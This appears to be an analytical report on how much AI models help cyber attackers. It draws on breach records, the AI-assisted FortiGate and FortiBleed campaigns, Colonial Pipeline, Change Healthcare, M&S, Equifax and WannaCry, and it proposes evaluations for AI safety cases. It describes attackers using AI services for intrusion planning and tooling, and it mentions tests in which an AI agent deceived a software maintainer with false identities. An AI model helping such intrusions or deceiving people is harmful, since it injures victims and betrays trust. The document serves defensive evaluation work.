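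Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score adds three components: the attacker's threat profile, how much the model contributed to the harm he asked for, and the actual or potential impact. Traditional formulas multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so the result is zero if any of them is zero. Guru and colleagues chose addition to catch cases where one component is missing. Their example is a beginner who accidentally produces a self-spreading exploit while experimenting with a coding agent. He had no malicious intent, so multiplication would give a risk of zero, but addition still flags the case. They acknowledge that the score doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

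Technical sophistication is one component of the score, but Guru and colleagues found that it correlated only weakly with the rest (r = 0.28). Differences in skill therefore account for about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score. The number of techniques was no better a guide, with a correlation of 0.27. The espionage campaign GTG-1002 scored the maximum of 100 with 30 techniques, and several low-risk accounts used more. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the least skilled actors used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20.

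The study supports the conclusion that people with little apparent skill sought help with almost as wide a range of techniques as experts did. A developer who tests only the most difficult technique will therefore miss most of what these people ask for. But the results don't prove that AI has made an attacker's own skill unimportant, because the score doesn't measure whether attacks succeeded, which is where skill might matter most. Skilled attackers may also ask for less help, which would lower the model's contribution and weaken the correlation with skill. And if the best attackers are good at avoiding detection, the experts in the data may be the careless ones.

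The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second, mostly because of a shift from low to medium risk. Guru and colleagues say that better detection may explain part of the rise. Verizon, which received 11 months of Anthropic's data, reports that fewer than 1% of accounts were high or critical risk.

Phishing fell by 8.6%, while account discovery (finding out what user accounts exist on a system) rose by 8.9%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift in what attackers wanted, from getting into networks towards working inside them, which a flaw-finding test doesn't measure. The shift is modest, though, and the median number of techniques stayed at 16 throughout.

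Guru and colleagues treat the use of AI for lateral movement as the strongest marker of a high-risk attacker. Accounts that used AI this way had an average risk score of 56.4, against 46.8 for all accounts. However, lateral movement has one of the highest weights in their scoring, so some of the difference may come from that weighting.

### Common techniques and rare ones

Verizon and Anthropic analysed 793 accounts from the 11-month dataset. Among 837 observations of AI-assisted initial access, 44% involved phishing and 32% involved exploiting flaws. The share for exploitation was almost the same as in the breach records, but the share for phishing was nearly three times as large. One possible reason is that attackers ask language models for help with tasks the models are obviously good at, such as writing messages.

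Verizon reports that phishing's share of breaches has barely changed in years, and suggests that AI may not be making phishing more successful against organisations. That is possible, but the share could also stay level if breaches by every route were increasing. The data also exclude fraud against individuals, which Verizon thinks AI could have affected in ways Verizon can't measure.

The joint analysis also examined whether attackers were using AI for unusual techniques. MITRE publishes a list of known malware and hacking tools and the techniques each one uses. For each of 9,897 observations, the analysts counted how many listed programs used the same technique, assuming that a technique few programs use is rare in practice. The median was 55 programs, and under 2.5% of observations involved a technique used by one program or none. Verizon concludes that AI mainly helps attackers automate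 and scale up techniques that defenders already know how to detect.

This measure is of little use for tracking the discovery of new flaws. ATT&CK has one technique for exploiting internet-facing software, whether the flaw is ten years old or unknown to the software's maker. An attacker who used Claude to find a zero-day in a web server could therefore appear in the data as someone using a common technique. ATT&CK also has no entry for an AI system that runs a whole attack by itself, which Guru and colleagues consider the most dangerous behaviour they saw.

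The 2.5% is also a share of observations, not of attackers. It amounts to about 247 of the 9,897 observations, which could have come from a handful of accounts or from as many as 31% of the 793 accounts, with one observation each.

The data can't show how much the AI system helped attackers, because every account in the study had access to it. A developer might cite the median of 55 to defend an inability argument, since an AI system may add little to a technique that dozens of downloadable programs already use. But a novice who can't get a downloaded program to work may gain a lot from a model that can adapt it for him.

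### Whether past attacks predict future ones

The account data come from one company and include only people it caught. An attacker could use another company's model, or run a downloadable one on their own computer, where no provider can see what they do. Anthropic and Verizon are also not entirely independent of each other. Anthropic contributed data to Verizon's report, and theCUBE Research notes that Verizon takes part in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's study of its most capable model's hacking abilities before a wider release. This connection matters more for the joint analysis than for the figures on how breaches began, because those figures draw on Verizon's much wider set of contributors.

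A bigger limitation is that the breach data end in October 2025. TechTarget's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* points out that this was before the release of Claude Mythos Preview, which Guru and colleagues describe as approaching the most skilled human researchers at finding and exploiting flaws. Their study covers the generally available models that attackers were using, so it can't show what attackers would do with Mythos.

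Attackers' past choices also reflect how hard each method was at the time. In Schneier's terms, they took the cheapest branch of the attack tree, which was rarely finding a new flaw because that took scarce skill and a lot of time. If AI makes finding flaws easy, attackers may prefer it even where phishing still works. Verizon also raises the possibility that AI will let attackers develop and maintain exploits for more flaws at once than they can now.

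This objection is weaker when old records are used to criticise an inability argument, because developers make that argument about models that fail the flaw-finding test. A model that can't find new flaws doesn't make finding them easier, so attackers who rely on it have much the same reasons as before to use stolen passwords, phone calls and known flaws. Past behaviour is a worse guide to how attackers would use a model that passes, but then the developer can no longer claim inability based on that test. The records could still mislead if attackers have another AI system that finds flaws for them. The developer would then need to ask what its own model adds to the later steps, such as turning a flaw into a working attack or operating inside the network.

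## Weak passwords: the FortiGate campaign of 2026

Breach records leave out failed attacks, but in early 2026 one attacker left notes on both his failures and his successes. He used commercial AI services to help him break into hundreds of firewalls, and he kept his plans, programs and stolen data on a server that anyone could open. Researchers at Amazon found the server and described the campaign in *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), a report from AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business. Cybersecurity Dive dates the report to 20 February, two days after the last activity the report covers.

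The attacker speaks Russian and was probably after money. AWS thinks the attacker was one person or a small group with no state backing, and rates their basic technical skill as low to medium. Between 11 January and 18 February, they got into more than 600 FortiGate devices in over 55 countries, or about 15 a day. These devices, made by Fortinet, are firewalls that control the traffic between an organisation's network and the internet. Many also let staff connect to the network remotely.

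He searched the internet for devices whose management pages, where administrators change the settings, were open to outsiders, and tried commonly reused passwords on them. If a device required only a password, a correct guess was enough to get in. AWS saw no exploitation of a FortiGate vulnerability.

Each device's configuration file contained more passwords and a map of the network behind the firewall. The attacker used these to log in to internal networks, and at several organisations he copied the entire database of login credentials. He also tried to get into backup servers. Ransomware gangs often do this first, because a victim that can restore its files has less reason to pay.

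CyberInsider's *Hacker used AI to breach 600 FortiGate appliances across 55 countries* (2026) summarises an independent researcher's investigation of what appears to be the same campaign. The investigation describes a break-in at an industrial gas company in the Asia-Pacific region, where the attacker probably decrypted the stored passwords with scripts linked to a Fortinet flaw catalogued in 2019. He may therefore have used a known vulnerability after all, but only once he was already inside.

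### What the AI services supplied

The attacker used at least two commercial AI services. He used one to write most of his software and plan his attacks, and the other when he got stuck inside a network. In one case he gave an AI service a complete map of a victim's internal network, along with working logins, and asked how to reach the machines he couldn't get into.

The AI-written programs sorted the stolen configuration files, connected to victims' networks, listed the machines there and gathered the results on dashboards. The AI-written plans included step-by-step instructions, time estimates and expected success rates. AI also wrote reports on the operation. AWS says so much custom software would normally suggest a well-resourced development team. The code was poor but good enough for this attacker. It broke on unusual inputs, and more work had gone into its formatting than its function.

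According to CyberInsider, one of his programs worked through 2,516 targets in 106 countries. Another sent its findings to two language models, DeepSeek and Claude, which returned attack plans while the intrusions were under way. The 2,516 targets and Amazon's 600 devices come from different investigations, so dividing 600 by 2,516 wouldn't give a success rate. The 600 devices also can't be counted as 600 organisations, because AWS found clusters of devices that seemed to belong to a single large organisation or to a managed service provider, a company that runs networks for its clients.

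The attacker also improved his tools quickly. *AI Autopsy* (Williams, 2026) reports that in December 2025 he was using a publicly available program to connect AI models to hacking tools, and that within eight weeks he had replaced it with an automated system of his own.

### What an exploit test would have predicted

AWS found that even with AI, the attacker couldn't compile custom exploits, work out why an exploit had failed, or improvise when the standard approaches didn't work. He tried to exploit several known flaws but largely failed at anything beyond the simplest automated attacks. He wrote in his notes that services had already been patched, the connections he needed were closed, or the flaw didn't affect the victim's version of the software. He concluded that one victim's key systems were "well-protected".

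Suppose a developer had tested, before the campaign, whether its model could help someone like this attacker develop exploits. The attacker would probably have done badly, and the developer could have correctly concluded that the model didn't make him an exploit developer. But the inability argument would still have failed, because he could break into hundreds of networks without developing exploits.

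The failed exploits are weaker evidence about the AI models themselves, because an expert who tried the same published flaws on patched systems would also have failed unless he had other flaws to try. A developer who looked only at a model's solo score on capture-the-flag tasks might have expected this attacker to be good at exploiting flaws, but the attacker couldn't tell why the model's instructions weren't working.

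AI's performance on more ordinary tasks would have predicted the campaign better. In *Criminal AI doesn't need super hackers* (2026), Douglas McKee, who runs vulnerability research at the security company Rapid7, argues that AI helps criminals mainly by making routine work faster and easier to repeat. He thinks this matters more at present than whether AI can find new flaws. In the FortiGate campaign, the routine work was scripting, planning and keeping track of many targets.

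Evaluators could test scripting by asking people with little training to write a program that organises a large set of made-up configuration files, some incomplete or badly formatted. They could test planning by giving participants a map of a simulated network and measuring how much further those with the AI system get than those with only a search engine. Some machines should behave differently from what the map suggests, since this attacker struggled when conditions differed from the plan.

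Tests of how well someone attacks many targets need to count successful break-ins, because a success rate misses the gain from attacking more often. An attacker who gets into one of ten organisations a week without AI, and three of a hundred with it, has three times as many victims even though his success rate has fallen from 10% to 3%. A useful test would give each participant many simulated organisations, some well defended and some not, and count how many of each kind he gets into in a fixed time.

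Any capable model would probably do well on the scripting task, because sorting configuration files is normal work for a network administrator. A developer therefore couldn't use that task to argue that its model is unable to help attackers. The developer would have to show that the model adds little to what attackers already have, or rely on safeguards to prevent misuse.

### How much AI mattered

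AWS says that an operation of this size would previously have required a much larger and more skilled team. This is an expert judgement, since nobody knows what this attacker would have managed without AI. AWS also sells security services and recommends several of them at the end of its report. But the independent investigation supports the main findings, including the attacker's failures against patched and hardened systems.

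Both investigations rely on files that a careless attacker left in public. As with the banned accounts, more skilled attackers may be missing from the evidence.

*When are attacks truly driven by AI?*, an earlier SC Media column by McKee, argues that recent attacks on Fortinet devices were traditional automation. In his view, the attackers planned a sequence of steps and their software carried it out. AI may have helped write the software, but he would call an attack AI-enabled only if AI also helped decide what to do next. McKee doesn't mention Amazon's findings, which came out the same day, according to SC Media.

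By McKee's definition, the campaign Amazon described seems at least partly AI-enabled. The models suggested next steps during live intrusions, and Williams reports that the attacker had authorised an AI coding agent to run some hacking tools without his approval each time. But a developer estimating uplift also needs to count AI's help with writing the software, because a program that AI wrote the week before can add as many victims as an AI system that makes decisions during the attack.

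Nick Harris, a security executive whom Williams interviewed, takes a position between the two. He calls the campaign "standard automation via custom tooling" and doubts that AI was part of the attack itself. He worries mainly that AI lowers the skill needed to build such tools.

AI probably helped less with breaking in than with the work that followed. McKee points out that the Mirai malware reached enormous numbers of devices without AI, and automated password guessing doesn't require much intelligence. Sorting hundreds of stolen configurations and planning what to do in each network takes more work, and one person would normally have run out of time to do it.

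The attacker also had tools that he hadn't asked AI to write. Team Cymru's *Tracking CyberStrikeAI Usage* found that an internet address from Amazon's report was running CyberStrikeAI, an open-source platform that combines AI with more than 100 existing security tools. If he had lost one of his two commercial AI services, he could have used the other, or perhaps continued with free tools.

This creates a problem for measuring uplift one model at a time. Suppose either of two models would have been enough for the campaign, but the attacker could have done very little without at least one of them. If each developer treats the other's model as already available, both can truthfully report no uplift, even though AI made the campaign possible. Comparing each model with non-AI tools avoids this, but it doesn't show whether withholding one model would have prevented any harm.

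### Many soft targets or one hardened target

A developer could reply that, according to AWS, the attacker moved on to softer targets when he met stronger defences. An expert might have stayed and found a way in. The campaign therefore shows that the password route can reach many soft targets, but not that it can reach every target an expert could. For a hardened target, exploit development may still be the right skill to test.

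How much this reply helps depends on whether the attacker needs a particular target. If 2% of organisations had an exposed management page with a guessable password (an invented figure), an attacker who tried 10,000 could expect to get into 200, but one who wanted a particular power company would have only a 2% chance. Trying again wouldn't help much, because a page that is closed to outsiders today will probably be closed tomorrow.

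But if any of 50 power companies will do, the chance that he can get into at least one is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%,

assuming their defences are independent. Power companies probably have better defences than most organisations. If only 0.1% of them were vulnerable, the figure would be about 5%. An inability argument about one named company could thus survive evidence that would seriously weaken an argument about power companies in general.

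An attacker can also reach a well-defended network through a poorly defended one. If some of the compromised firewalls belonged to managed service providers, the attacker may have gained a way into their clients' networks, even where the clients' own firewalls were secure. AWS doesn't report that he entered any client's network this way.

The developer could also point out that breaking into a network isn't the same as causing severe harm. AWS describes the attacker's interest in backup servers as a potential precursor to ransomware, and Williams, writing a month later, also describes preparations for ransomware. The credential thefts were real breaches, but the financial damage is unknown.

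Even successful extortion might not have reached the threshold for severe harm that some safety cases use. If each of the 600 devices had belonged to a different organisation, and each had paid the median ransom in Verizon's data, $139,875, the total would have been about $84 million. That is far below the $1 billion that the reviewers of DeepMind's safety case set for severe harm. Victims also lose business while their systems are down, but losses, including ransoms, would have had to average about $1.7 million per device to reach $1 billion.

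### A later campaign that ended in ransomware

A larger campaign against Fortinet devices, known as FortiBleed, came to light in June 2026. It also relied on guessed and reused passwords, and shows that such attacks can end in ransomware. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Credential Compromise of FortiGate Devices ("FortiBleed")* (2026) says that an attacker leaked credentials for more than 70,000 devices. Investigators haven't shown that the attacker in Amazon's report was involved.

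The threat-intelligence company SOCRadar gained access to the FortiBleed attackers' internal files. SecurityWeek reports its figures:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| FortiGate login portals scanned | about 11,250 |
| Targets where attackers gained administrator access | 409 |
| Targets where they completed the full chain, including control of the internal network | 354 |
| Incidents that ended in ransomware | 12 |

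Attackers gained administrator access to only about 3.6% of the portals scanned, but 87% of the targets where they did then lost control of their internal networks. SOCRadar's *FortiBleed Unmasked* (2026) reports that one attacker was logging in to the pages that two ransomware groups, Lynx and INC, use to negotiate with victims. These logins are much stronger evidence of extortion than an interest in backup servers is.

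Only 12 of the 354 full intrusions had ended in ransomware when SOCRadar published its figures in July. The number could rise. SOCRadar describes the people behind FortiBleed as an initial access broker, meaning they break into networks and sell the access to other criminals, and a buyer might not use that access for months.

Obtaining some of these passwords may originally have taken expert skill, even though the people who reused them did not need to exploit a flaw. Unit 42 (2026), the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, thinks the attackers' first password list probably came partly from older breaches, including some that began with an exploited flaw. Fortinet told ITPro (*Passwords nicked for nearly 74,000 Fortinet devices*) that the leaked data was probably a mixture of old material and guessed passwords, though the security company Hudson Rock disputed this.

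FortiBleed is weaker evidence of what a low-skilled attacker can do alone. In Risky Business' *Fortibleed* (2026), SOCRadar's security chief describes a team of about 20 people that used AI to design, build and run the campaign. A group that size can divide the work and may include experts, so its ransomware attacks don't prove that the attacker in Amazon's report could have carried out his own.

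## Stolen logins and help-desk calls: three costly attacks

Investigators have tied few of the FortiGate intrusions to serious damage, but criminals have caused major disruption after getting in by equally ordinary means. Three such attacks are unusually well documented because the victims' executives had to answer lawmakers' questions. The attacks hit the American fuel company Colonial Pipeline in 2021, the American medical-payment processor Change Healthcare in 2024, and the British retailer Marks & Spencer in 2025.

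### Colonial Pipeline, 2021

Colonial's pipeline runs for 5,500 miles and carries about 45% of the fuel used on the US East Coast. The company hired the security firm Mandiant to investigate the attack, and *Prepared Statement* (Carmakal, 2021) presented Mandiant's findings to Congress. The earliest sign of the intrusion was on 29 April 2021, when an attacker used an employee's username and password to log in to Colonial's virtual private network (VPN), which lets staff connect remotely. The login used an old VPN profile that didn't ask for a one-time passcode.

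Joseph Blount, Colonial's chief executive, told the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs in June 2021 that the password was a complicated one (*Threats to Critical Infrastructure*, 2022), so the attacker probably didn't guess it. The next day he told a House committee that the employee had apparently used the same login on another website and that hackers had obtained it there, according to the Texas Food and Fuel Association's *Colonial CEO Says Poor Password Practices Led to Ransomware Attack*.

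The attackers copied nearly 100 gigabytes of data in two hours and encrypted Colonial's office systems. Blount (2021), in *Testimony of Joseph Blount*, says that an employee found the ransom note just before 5 a.m. on 7 May. By 6:10 staff had shut down the whole pipeline to stop the malware from spreading to the network that controls it. CISA's *DarkSide Ransomware* (2021), an advisory from the American cybersecurity agency and the FBI, found no indication that the attackers had reached that network.

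Drivers bought fuel in a panic before Colonial began to restart the pipeline on 12 May. One senator said nearly 16,000 filling stations were without fuel, and the House Oversight Committee (2021) wrote that prices had reached their highest level in six and a half years. Colonial paid a ransom of 75 bitcoin, then worth about $4.4 million, and the Department of Justice later seized 63.7 of them. The ransom is a poor measure of the harm, much of which presumably fell on people who had nothing to do with Colonial.

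Encrypting office computers was enough to stop the flow of fuel, because Colonial couldn't run the pipeline without some of its office systems. Blount told the senators that repairing them was quicker than operating the whole line by hand. A developer worried about an attack like this might test whether a model can help someone tamper with industrial control systems, which few people know how to do, but this attacker didn't need that skill. It would still matter to an attacker who wanted to damage the equipment. Carmakal says that intrusions into control systems are rarer but can have far larger effects, and he cites the disruption of Ukraine's power supply in 2015 and 2016.

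### Change Healthcare, 2024

Change Healthcare, part of UnitedHealth Group, passes claims and payments between doctors, pharmacies and insurers. It handles 15 billion transactions a year, according to SC Media's *Change Healthcare incident caused by compromised Citrix credentials*. On 12 February 2024, criminals used stolen credentials to log in to its portal for remote desktop access. UnitedHealth's chief executive told the Senate that the portal had no multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password (Witty, 2024, *Testimony of Andrew Witty*).

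Once inside, the attackers moved from system to system in what Witty calls "more sophisticated ways" and copied data. Nine days after the login they deployed ransomware, which encrypted Change's systems. UnitedHealth didn't yet know how they had got in, so it cut off all connections to Change's data centres. It then rebuilt Change's technology from the ground up and replaced thousands of laptops.

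Pharmacists had to submit claims by hand, and some medical practices struggled to pay their staff. Almost all pharmacies could process claims again by 7 March, but when Witty testified on 1 May, Change's payment processing was still at about 86% of its earlier level. The American Hospital Association (AHA, 2024) calls the attack the most consequential ever on American health care.

Witty says he decided to pay the ransom but doesn't give the amount, which SC Media puts at a reported $22 million. By 26 April, UnitedHealth had also advanced more than $6.5 billion to healthcare providers in early payments and interest-free loans. That figure gives some idea of how much money the attack held up, but it isn't the cost of the attack, because providers would have received the early payments eventually and have to repay the loans. Of the three attacks, this one is the most likely to have passed the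 $1 billion threshold for severe harm that the reviewers of DeepMind's safety case used.

### Marks & Spencer, 2025

Attackers got into Marks & Spencer's (M&S) systems on 17 April 2025 by impersonating a particular person whose details they had. Archie Norman, the chairman, calls this "sophisticated impersonation" in the House of Commons Business and Trade Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025) and says that a third party was also involved in the way they got in. He doesn't say whether they telephoned, though a call to a help desk asking for a new password would fit his description.

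M&S noticed the intrusion two days later and shut down many of its systems to contain it. Claims Journal's *UK Companies Should Have to Disclose Major Cyberattacks, M&S Says* (2025) reports that more than half its systems were unaffected at the height of the attack, but that it had to suspend online shopping for nearly seven weeks. Norman expected the attack to cost £300 million in profit (roughly $400 million) before insurance, and M&S hoped to claim back more than a third, according to the technology news site DIGIT. He estimated the closed website cost £10 million a week. Seven weeks at that rate would account for less than a quarter of the £300 million, so much of the rest presumably came from disruption in shops and warehouses.

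Over the previous two or three years, M&S had tripled its security staff to 80 and doubled its security spending. But about 50,000 people worked on its systems, and Norman pointed out that an attacker potentially had to get lucky with only one of them.

In all three attacks, the victim added to the disruption by shutting down its own systems. Each company defends that decision and may well be right. But such shutdowns can let an attacker cause more harm than his technical skill would allow, because a company that doesn't know how far he has got may have to assume the worst. Blount told the senators that even a 1% chance of malware in the control network would have justified closing the pipeline.

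These cases show that low-skill entry can lead to serious harm, but they don't show how often it does. UnitedHealth says it repels more than 450,000 attempted intrusions a year, but some successful attacks never become public. Norman told the MPs he had reason to believe that two large British companies had suffered major attacks in the previous four months without reporting them.

### An easy way in doesn't make the rest easy

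A stolen password at first gives an attacker only the access its owner had. To hold a large company to ransom, he must still learn how the network is laid out, gain control of more important systems, copy valuable data and spread the ransomware before anyone stops him. Attackers were inside Colonial's network for eight days before an employee found the ransom note, and inside Change Healthcare's for nine days before they deployed their ransomware.

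It is hard to judge how much skill this took. Witty doesn't explain what was sophisticated about the attackers' movements, and a chief executive has an interest in calling his attackers sophisticated. The difficulty also depends on the target. Norman says that M&S's mix of old and new systems made its network harder to divide into separate compartments, and that would have made it easier for an intruder to move around.

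Suppose an attacker has a 90% chance of obtaining a working login and, once inside, a 2% chance of completing the later steps (both figures are invented). The overall chance of success is 0.9 × 0.02 = 1.8%. An AI system that made the login certain would raise this only to 2%, but one that raised the chance of completing the later steps to 10% would raise it to 9%. If entry is already easy, a developer should worry more about whether its model helps with the later steps.

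This point can also help a developer make an inability argument. An attacker who wants to encrypt a company's most important systems has to find and control them, whether he got in with a zero-day or a phone call. In Schneier's attack tree, this step would be on every route to that harm. If the attacker has almost no chance of completing it even with the model's help, the harm is unlikely by any route. A model's failure on a test of flaw-finding doesn't give that assurance. But the argument works only if the attacker can't get somebody else to do the step for him.

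### Skills that attackers can hire

The people who broke into these companies probably hadn't written the ransomware they used. DarkSide, the group behind the Colonial attack, offered ransomware as a service to partners called affiliates, who broke into companies, stole their data and deployed the ransomware. Dark Reading's *UnitedHealth Congressional Testimony Reveals Rampant Security Fails* describes the attackers of Change Healthcare as affiliates of another ransomware group, ALPHV. It says they may have got the stolen login from an initial access broker, though nobody has established this. M&S believed whoever started the attack on it was working with DragonForce, a ransomware operation.

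DarkSide's affiliates paid for the service out of the ransom. Paladin Capital Group's *US Authorities Seize the Affiliate's Share of the DarkSide Ransom* reproduces an analysis by Elliptic, a company that traces cryptocurrency, which found that the 63.7 bitcoin the authorities seized made up most of the affiliate's share. The affiliate therefore received at least 85% of the 75-bitcoin ransom, which left DarkSide's owners with at most 15%, or about $660,000 at the time.

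An affiliate on these terms doesn't need the money to hire a programmer. The data analyst in the safety-case template has a budget of only $1,000, but that doesn't rule out services he can get on commission. He would have to find a ransomware group and presumably convince it that he could do his share of the work. He may not need to be an expert, since Carmakal says the groups using DarkSide showed "varying levels of technical sophistication".

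Criminals also had a way to settle disputes. In May 2021, six days after Colonial found the ransom note, DarkSide's operators announced that they had lost access to their servers and were closing. Several people then complained on criminal forums that DarkSide owed them money. Some privately sent evidence to the forum administrators, who confirmed their claims were legitimate.

This market makes uplift harder to estimate. If a criminal can already buy a login and get ransomware in return for a share of the ransom, an AI system that writes ransomware may add little to what he can do. But his partners might cheat him and can disappear within a week. An AI system that did a partner's work would spare him that partner's share and those risks. It would also help criminals whom no group would accept as an affiliate.

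A proxy for this kind of attack should therefore give participants what they could buy and test the remaining steps. Participants could start with a working login to a simulated company and a harmless program in place of ransomware. Evaluators would then measure how many participants, with and without the AI system, reach the systems that the company can't operate without. The Colonial and Change Healthcare attacks suggest allowing about a week. Some of the simulated companies should have M&S's mixture of old and new systems, because a model might help on a network like that but not on a well-divided one. Evaluators could also let some participants hire a specialist for the hardest step, since AI might make people better at finding and directing partners.

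### Experiments on AI and deception

Impersonating someone well also takes skill, and researchers have tested whether AI can supply it. In a 2024 experiment by Heiding and colleagues, AI-written emails had a 54% click rate, the same as emails written by experts, compared with 12% for an ordinary scam email. The researchers describe this as a significant improvement on similar studies a year earlier. AI has advanced a great deal since then, so current models could probably do better if they didn't refuse.

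But after clicking, the victim still has to enter a password or run a program before the attacker gets in, and a stolen password may be useless if the account has a second login factor. Suppose 20% of people who click enter their password, and 10% of those passwords let the attacker in (both figures are invented). A 54% click rate would then give him a 1.1% chance of entry per email, compared with 0.24% for a 12% click rate. The AI emails would still be 4.5 times as effective, but only if the people who click on them are as likely to enter a password as those who click on the other emails. They might be more likely to if a convincing email keeps them fooled for longer, or less likely to if it draws clicks from careful people who then notice that the login page is fake.

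Click rates also matter less when the attacker can try many employees. If he sends ordinary scam emails to 20 people, each with an independent 12% chance of clicking, the chance that at least one clicks is

1 − 0.88²⁰ ≈ 92%.

AI can't add much to that. But if he has to deceive one particular person, raising the chance from 12% to 54% makes a big difference.

Some newer studies measure what people think of a message rather than what they do about it. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) tested AI-written emails based on people's public social media posts. One group of participants rated these, and another rated phishing emails from the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body. The reported statistics imply at least 67 participants, and the two groups had similar knowledge of phishing. The AI emails averaged 4.17 for realism, against 3.77 for the others. Among 35 AI emails, the more personalised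 ones tended to seem less suspicious (a correlation of −0.49).

This suggests that personal details make a message more believable, which fits Norman's account of an attacker who had the right details. But people asked to rate how suspicious an email looks are already on their guard, so their ratings can't predict how many people would click on it at work.

There is less evidence on voice calls. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) notes that people comply with telephone scams more readily when they have to respond in real time, but that few experiments have examined how people judge AI voices in realistic scam calls. This gap matters for judging whether AI could help with an attack on a help desk.

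*Aegis* (2026) compares human callers with synthetic speech in attacks on AI voice agents. Three participants had ten turns of conversation to achieve each assigned goal. They were consistently better than the synthetic speech at getting past identity checks, perhaps because people improvise better when asked an unexpected question. Neither was consistently better at the other four kinds of attack. Three callers are too few for a firm conclusion, and an employee may be easier or harder to fool than a voice agent. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that an AI system that writes like an expert fraudster can also talk like one.

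AI deception has also appeared outside phishing studies. In tests in July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute saw an AI agent use false identities against a software maintainer.

### Why tests of deception are rarer than hacking exercises

A developer can run a capture-the-flag task a thousand times overnight without human participants, and the model either recovers the hidden string or doesn't. An experiment on deception needs people to deceive, and they will behave differently if they know about it in advance. If they don't know, the researchers are tricking people who haven't agreed to it, and an employee who falls for the trick may worry about his job.

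CISA advises companies to run simulated spear phishing attacks on their staff, so a company might let researchers add AI-written messages to an exercise it had already planned. The company would need to agree not to punish anyone who failed. The results would be more useful than those from volunteers, because the employees would be at work and busy with something else.

Experiments also need many people if the success rate is low. Suppose an unaided caller can persuade a help desk to reset a password on 5% of calls, and a caller with AI on 10%. Researchers would need about 430 calls of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance. A help desk that received hundreds of strange calls would soon become suspicious, so the researchers would have to spread the calls over many companies.

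Scoring is also difficult because a researcher can count people who open a message, click a link, enter a password or approve a login, and an AI system might look dangerous on one of these measures and harmless on another. For a help-desk call, the best measure is probably whether the employee resets the password without completing the required identity checks. That is close to what an attacker needs, and the company can cancel the new password before anyone uses it.

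The hardest part may be choosing whom to compare the AI system with. Heiding and colleagues' AI emails were 4.5 times as effective as the ordinary scam but no more effective than the experts' emails. That would be a large uplift for a novice who could only have sent the ordinary scam, but it would mostly save time for a skilled fraudster or a novice who could hire one. A good experiment needs capable human fraudsters as a baseline. Because fraudsters don't volunteer for research, professional testers, whom companies pay to try tricking their staff, are a reasonable substitute, but hiring them for hundreds of calls costs far more than another run of a capture-the-flag task.

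## Known software flaws instead of new ones

An attacker who can't trick anyone out of a password may still get in through a flaw that the software's maker has already announced and fixed, if the target hasn't installed the fix. In 2017, attackers used such flaws to steal personal data on nearly half of all Americans and, in a separate attack, to disrupt about a third of England's hospital trusts.

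### Equifax

Equifax, a credit bureau, collects people's financial records and sells reports on them to lenders. On 8 March 2017, a US government team warned the public about a flaw in Apache Struts, open-source software for building web applications. The flaw let outsiders run commands on an affected machine. According to *Data Protection* (2018), by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), somebody was scanning Equifax's systems for the flaw two days later. They found it on the website where consumers dispute errors in their credit reports and got in with software obtained from an unknown source. They checked that they could run commands but took nothing.

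The theft began on 13 May, 66 days after the warning. GAO describes it as a separate incident, so the thieves may not have been the people who ran the scan. While searching for sensitive data, the thieves found unencrypted usernames and passwords that gave them access to 48 databases beyond the three connected to the website. They ran about 9,000 queries over 76 days and took data on at least 145.5 million Americans.

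Equifax had tried to fix the flaw. Staff circulated the government's warning, but the mailing list was out of date and the people responsible for the website never received it. A scan a week later also missed the flaw. Equifax had a device that inspected network traffic for attacks, but it let encrypted traffic through unchecked because one of its digital certificates had expired about ten months before the breach.

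In 2020 American prosecutors charged four members of the Chinese military with the theft. According to the Department of Justice's *Chinese Military Personnel Charged with Computer Fraud, Economic Espionage and Wire Fraud*, they spent several weeks learning how the databases were organised and searching them for personal information. They allegedly routed their traffic through about 34 servers in nearly 20 countries and wiped log files every day. No court has tested these allegations, but if they are true, a military unit that could presumably have looked for a new flaw used a published one and put its effort into searching the databases and staying hidden. That fits GAO's general remark that attackers usually save custom-built tools for targets whose defences justify them.

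A model that couldn't find a new flaw in Apache Struts could still have helped with this attack. It probably wouldn't have helped much with the break-in, because people without AI broke in within days of the warning. But it might have shortened the weeks of searching. Evaluators could measure that effect by planting records in a simulated company's databases.

### WannaCry

WannaCry was ransomware that spread by itself between Windows computers. On 12 May 2017 it hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to *Investigation* (2017) by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog. The National Health Service (NHS) in England wasn't a specific target, but the attack affected at least 80 of its 236 trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other services. WannaCry infected 34 of these trusts and locked them out of devices. The other 46 reported disruption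 without an infection, often because they had shut down email and other systems as a precaution. WannaCry also infected 595 family doctors' practices. The NHS cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments, and five emergency departments had to send some patients elsewhere.

Microsoft had released a fix 59 days before the WannaCry attack, and the NHS's technology body had sent alerts in March and April telling organisations to install it. Every infected NHS organisation was running a version of Windows that was either unpatched or no longer supported. Even without the fix, they could have kept WannaCry out by managing their firewalls properly. That evening, a security researcher found and activated a "kill switch" that stopped WannaCry from locking more devices.

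Experts wrote EternalBlue, the exploit that WannaCry used. The Hill's *Symantec increasingly confident ransomware attack linked to North Korea* describes the tools as apparently stolen from the National Security Agency. A group called the Shadow Brokers published the exploit in April. The security company RiskSense then worked out how it functioned and released its own code so that testers could check their clients' systems. An FBI affidavit quoted in emptywheel's *In media res* (2018) dates that release to 9 May, three days before the outbreak, though emptywheel's own chronology puts it in April.

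The attackers already had the ransomware. Symantec, a security company, found that they had used an almost identical version in a small number of attacks between February and April. The earlier version differed only in that it used stolen credentials to spread through a network. IBTimes UK's *Symantec cyber sleuths* (2017) reports that in the first known case, on 10 February, it reached more than 100 computers within two minutes. By late March it had infected at least five more organisations.

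| Date in 2017 | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 February | The earlier version of WannaCry, which spreads with stolen logins, appears |
| 14 March | Microsoft releases a fix for the flaw |
| 15 April | The Shadow Brokers publish the exploit |
| 9 May | RiskSense releases its own code, according to the FBI |
| 12 May | WannaCry spreads worldwide using the exploit |

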